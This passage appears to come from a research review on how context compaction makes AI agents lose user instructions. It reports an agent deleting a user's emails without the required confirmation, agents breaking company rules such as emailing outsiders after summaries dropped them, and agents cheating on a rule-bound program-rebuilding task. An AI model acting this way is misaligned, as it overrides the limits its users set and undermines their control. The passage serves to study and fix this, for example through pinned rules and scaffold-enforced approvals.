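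Three examples show that this can happen but not how often. The paper also has a broader measure. It estimates the model's belief $q$ from its internal activity and the value $g(s,a)$ of each action from the model's own choices. The belief–action gap is the value lost by taking action $a$ instead of the best action under that belief:

$$R=\max_{a'}E_{s\sim q}\big[g(s,a')\big]-E_{s\sim q}\big[g(s,a)\big].$$

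The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 when it could reason first. But the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, on states not used to fit them. Guessing among four directions would predict 25% of them correctly. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from poor estimates of what the model was trying to do.

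In one study, researchers stopped a language model at many points in its reasoning about a grid world, asked which move it preferred, and questioned it about six facts. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct, so better information might not have prevented those switches. The grid world is simple and the model is small, so the figures may not apply to stronger agents.

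### A mailbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, posted on X about an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. She had told it to confirm before acting, and it began deleting her emails anyway. By her account, she had to run to her computer to stop it. She said that her large inbox had triggered compaction, and that compaction had lost her instruction. Her explanation is plausible, but this was a single incident, and nobody repeated the run with the instruction intact to test it.

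Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." After the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it and sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

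The zero before compaction is not a clean baseline, because the prompt to continue came only afterwards. Comparing 30 with 13 is fairer because both groups had the same summaries and mailboxes. This comparison supports Yue's explanation but also shows that an agent can break an instruction that is still in its context. The 100 sessions are not independent trials, because they combined 20 random seeds with five continuation messages.

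### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues call instructions of this kind side constraints. A side constraint governs how the agent does a task and stays in force until the user changes it or it no longer applies. The researchers wrote 15 examples and inserted each one into 50 long chats, 50 long sessions with tools and 50 long research sessions. In the standard test, the constraint appeared once, at the beginning of the context. GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained it.

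On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer contexts, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. A method that kept only the last five turns retained almost none. Constraints survived more often when they appeared near the end or when the context was short. In some tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens, about 90% survived.

The chat contexts consisted of about 128 separate conversations joined together, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first as out of date, although the standard wording said that it applied for the rest of the session. This can't explain all the losses, because each research context was a single continuous session, and gpt-oss-120b kept only 8.4% of the constraints when it summarised research sessions it had generated itself. The researchers also tested 126 constraints from real software issues,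 left in their original places, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Wang and colleagues tested behaviour by giving a model the summary and a question with two possible answers, one of which respected the constraint. After compaction, the model chose that answer about 54% of the time. When they added the constraint back after the summary, it did so 94–98% of the time.

### Present, compacted, absent and pinned

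Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, examined whether agents break rules after compaction removes them. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did a long stretch of harmless work before receiving a request it could not carry out without breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, so this measurement did not depend on a model's judgement. Seven models each did nine tasks three times under every condition.

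| Condition | Violations, all models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule present, full context | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rule present, then compacted | 30% | 0% | 59% |
| Rule never given | 47% | 33% | 63% |
| Rule pinned | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Pinned" means that the scaffold stored the rule outside the summary and put it back, word for word, after compaction.

Compaction mainly increased violations of rules that the model could learn only from its context. Violations rose from 0% to 50% for five company rules, such as a spending limit, but by about six percentage points for four general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Because of their training, models often follow general safety rules even when the rules are missing from the context. A test that covers only these familiar rules could therefore make compaction look much safer than it is.

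Further tests suggest that the missing rule caused the violations. The model GLM-5.1 committed no violations when the rule was in a long uncompressed context. Given a summary without the rule, it committed violations in 60% of sessions, and adding the rule to the same summary brought this back to zero. The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, each of three agents committed violations in 7% to 13% of sessions. When GLM-5.1 acted on a summary by DeepSeek-V4, it committed violations in 53% of sessions. These comparisons used only 15 sessions per pair of models.

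DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 16 of 27 sessions (59%) after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 (37%) when it had never received the rule. Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the sample is too small to establish that. When Chen cut the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

### Steady scores, missing rules

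Salle and colleagues used stronger models on tasks that can run for hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, did worse on the research test when compaction was frequent. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

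The program-rebuilding task came with three rules. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

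Part of the increase over time may reflect which models wrote the later summaries, because at the lowest threshold GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. Omissions also persist because a model that writes a new summary from an old one has no source for a rule that the old one left out.

In the runs where agents broke the rules, they started before the first compaction, so rules missing from the summaries did not explain when the cheating began. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already doing something forbidden may have little reason to restate the rule, so cheating could lead to the omission. They measured what the summaries contain and did not show that losing a rule caused a violation.

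They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which a model identified 269 constraints from users. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

- 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build;
- 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how to work;
- 36.8% of limits on scope, such as parts of a program to leave alone.

The sample is small, and models extracted the constraints, classified them and judged whether they survived. When a model from another family did the judging, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%. In the program-rebuilding test, a researcher checked 110 summaries and mostly agreed with the model judge. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge counted a rule as kept and the researcher did not, so the losses reported for that test are probably slightly low.

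The 81% in this study and the 17% found by Wang and colleagues estimate different rates. The real sessions in this study contained many instructions about the product itself, which a summary of the work would naturally mention. Wang and colleagues tested constraints that were often unrelated to the surrounding work, and mostly used smaller models to write the summaries.

### Why saved files hide the loss

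An agent that has written half a program can read its files after compaction to see what remains, but the files don't show that the user asked it to leave the database alone or to pause for review. A benchmark that scores only the finished program therefore measures the loss that the agent can repair from its files and misses the loss of such instructions.

*CompAct-Bench* measures how much the files contribute. Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through and cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish in the number of actions the original run had left. It succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, and in 68.5% with the best summariser.

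Some of this drop would have occurred without compaction. A task that the agent solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing the three-run screen, and the agent would still fail a fourth run 20% of the time.

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, saved files only | Coding, from original files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
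| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

In the last two columns, the agent had neither its history nor a summary. Late in a coding task, it still succeeded 71.9% of the time by continuing from its saved files. Search tasks leave little on disk, so later compaction could lose more evidence, and success fell.

These figures also help explain why Salle and colleagues saw little change in scores. Their agents could return to files and had no limit matched to the length of an earlier successful run, so they had more opportunity to rediscover what they had lost. *CompAct-Bench* doesn't test whether instructions survive compaction, because the agent receives the original task again afterward.

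Unlike most of the errors in earlier sections, a lost instruction may not be recoverable from further observations. A robot that loses track of its position may recover with its next few readings, but a coding agent that loses the user's instruction not to touch a file can run any number of tests without rediscovering it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
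| Ask the summariser to keep constraints | A targeted prompt still kept under 40% in chats (Wang and colleagues) | Rules still compete with task details for space |
| Mark the instruction as important | Retention rose from 24% to 38% in one tool-use test (Wang and colleagues) | Most instructions still disappeared |
| Save the full history in a file | No improvement in task scores (Salle and colleagues) | The agent has to know when to look |
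| Put the rule in a protected system prompt | Compaction caused no extra violations (Chen) | Usually only the operator can do this |
| Pin the rule | No violations in 189 sessions (Chen) | Someone has to identify the rule |
| Extract constraints separately | 90–95% retention (Wang and colleagues) | Some constraints are still missed |

Even when an agent's full history is saved to a file, the agent has little reason to search it for a rule that it no longer knows about. Salle and colleagues measured only task scores for this method, so they did not test whether it helped agents follow rules. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it on the research test, scoring about 0.24 instead of 0.38.

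If the scaffold compacts earlier, while the context is shorter, each compaction retains more, but the scaffold has to compact more often. If each compaction kept a rule 90% of the time, the rule would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

Pinning and extraction avoid this problem because they keep rules out of the repeated summaries. In Chen's tests, pinning used about 47 tokens and did not make agents refuse legitimate requests. Agents completed 99% of allowed actions with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in the ordinary context. The absence of violations is encouraging, but if the 189 sessions were independent, it would still be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1.6%.

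Wang and colleagues tested an extractor, a small model that reads each user message and adds any constraint to a list, which the scaffold attaches to the summary. Compliance on the two-answer questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extractor reads only user messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent found in a document. A working version also has to remove constraints that the user has withdrawn, or the agent may keep waiting for an approval it no longer needs.

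These methods only put the rule back in the model's context. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions after the user's message had repeated the instruction. For actions that could do serious harm, the scaffold can enforce the rule itself, like the shields described earlier. It could disable the delete tool until the user presses a button to approve, which would work even if the summary had lost every instruction. This method needs a condition that software can check, such as whether the user has approved a deletion. An instruction like "make only small changes" is harder to check, so the agent can follow it only if it stays in the context.
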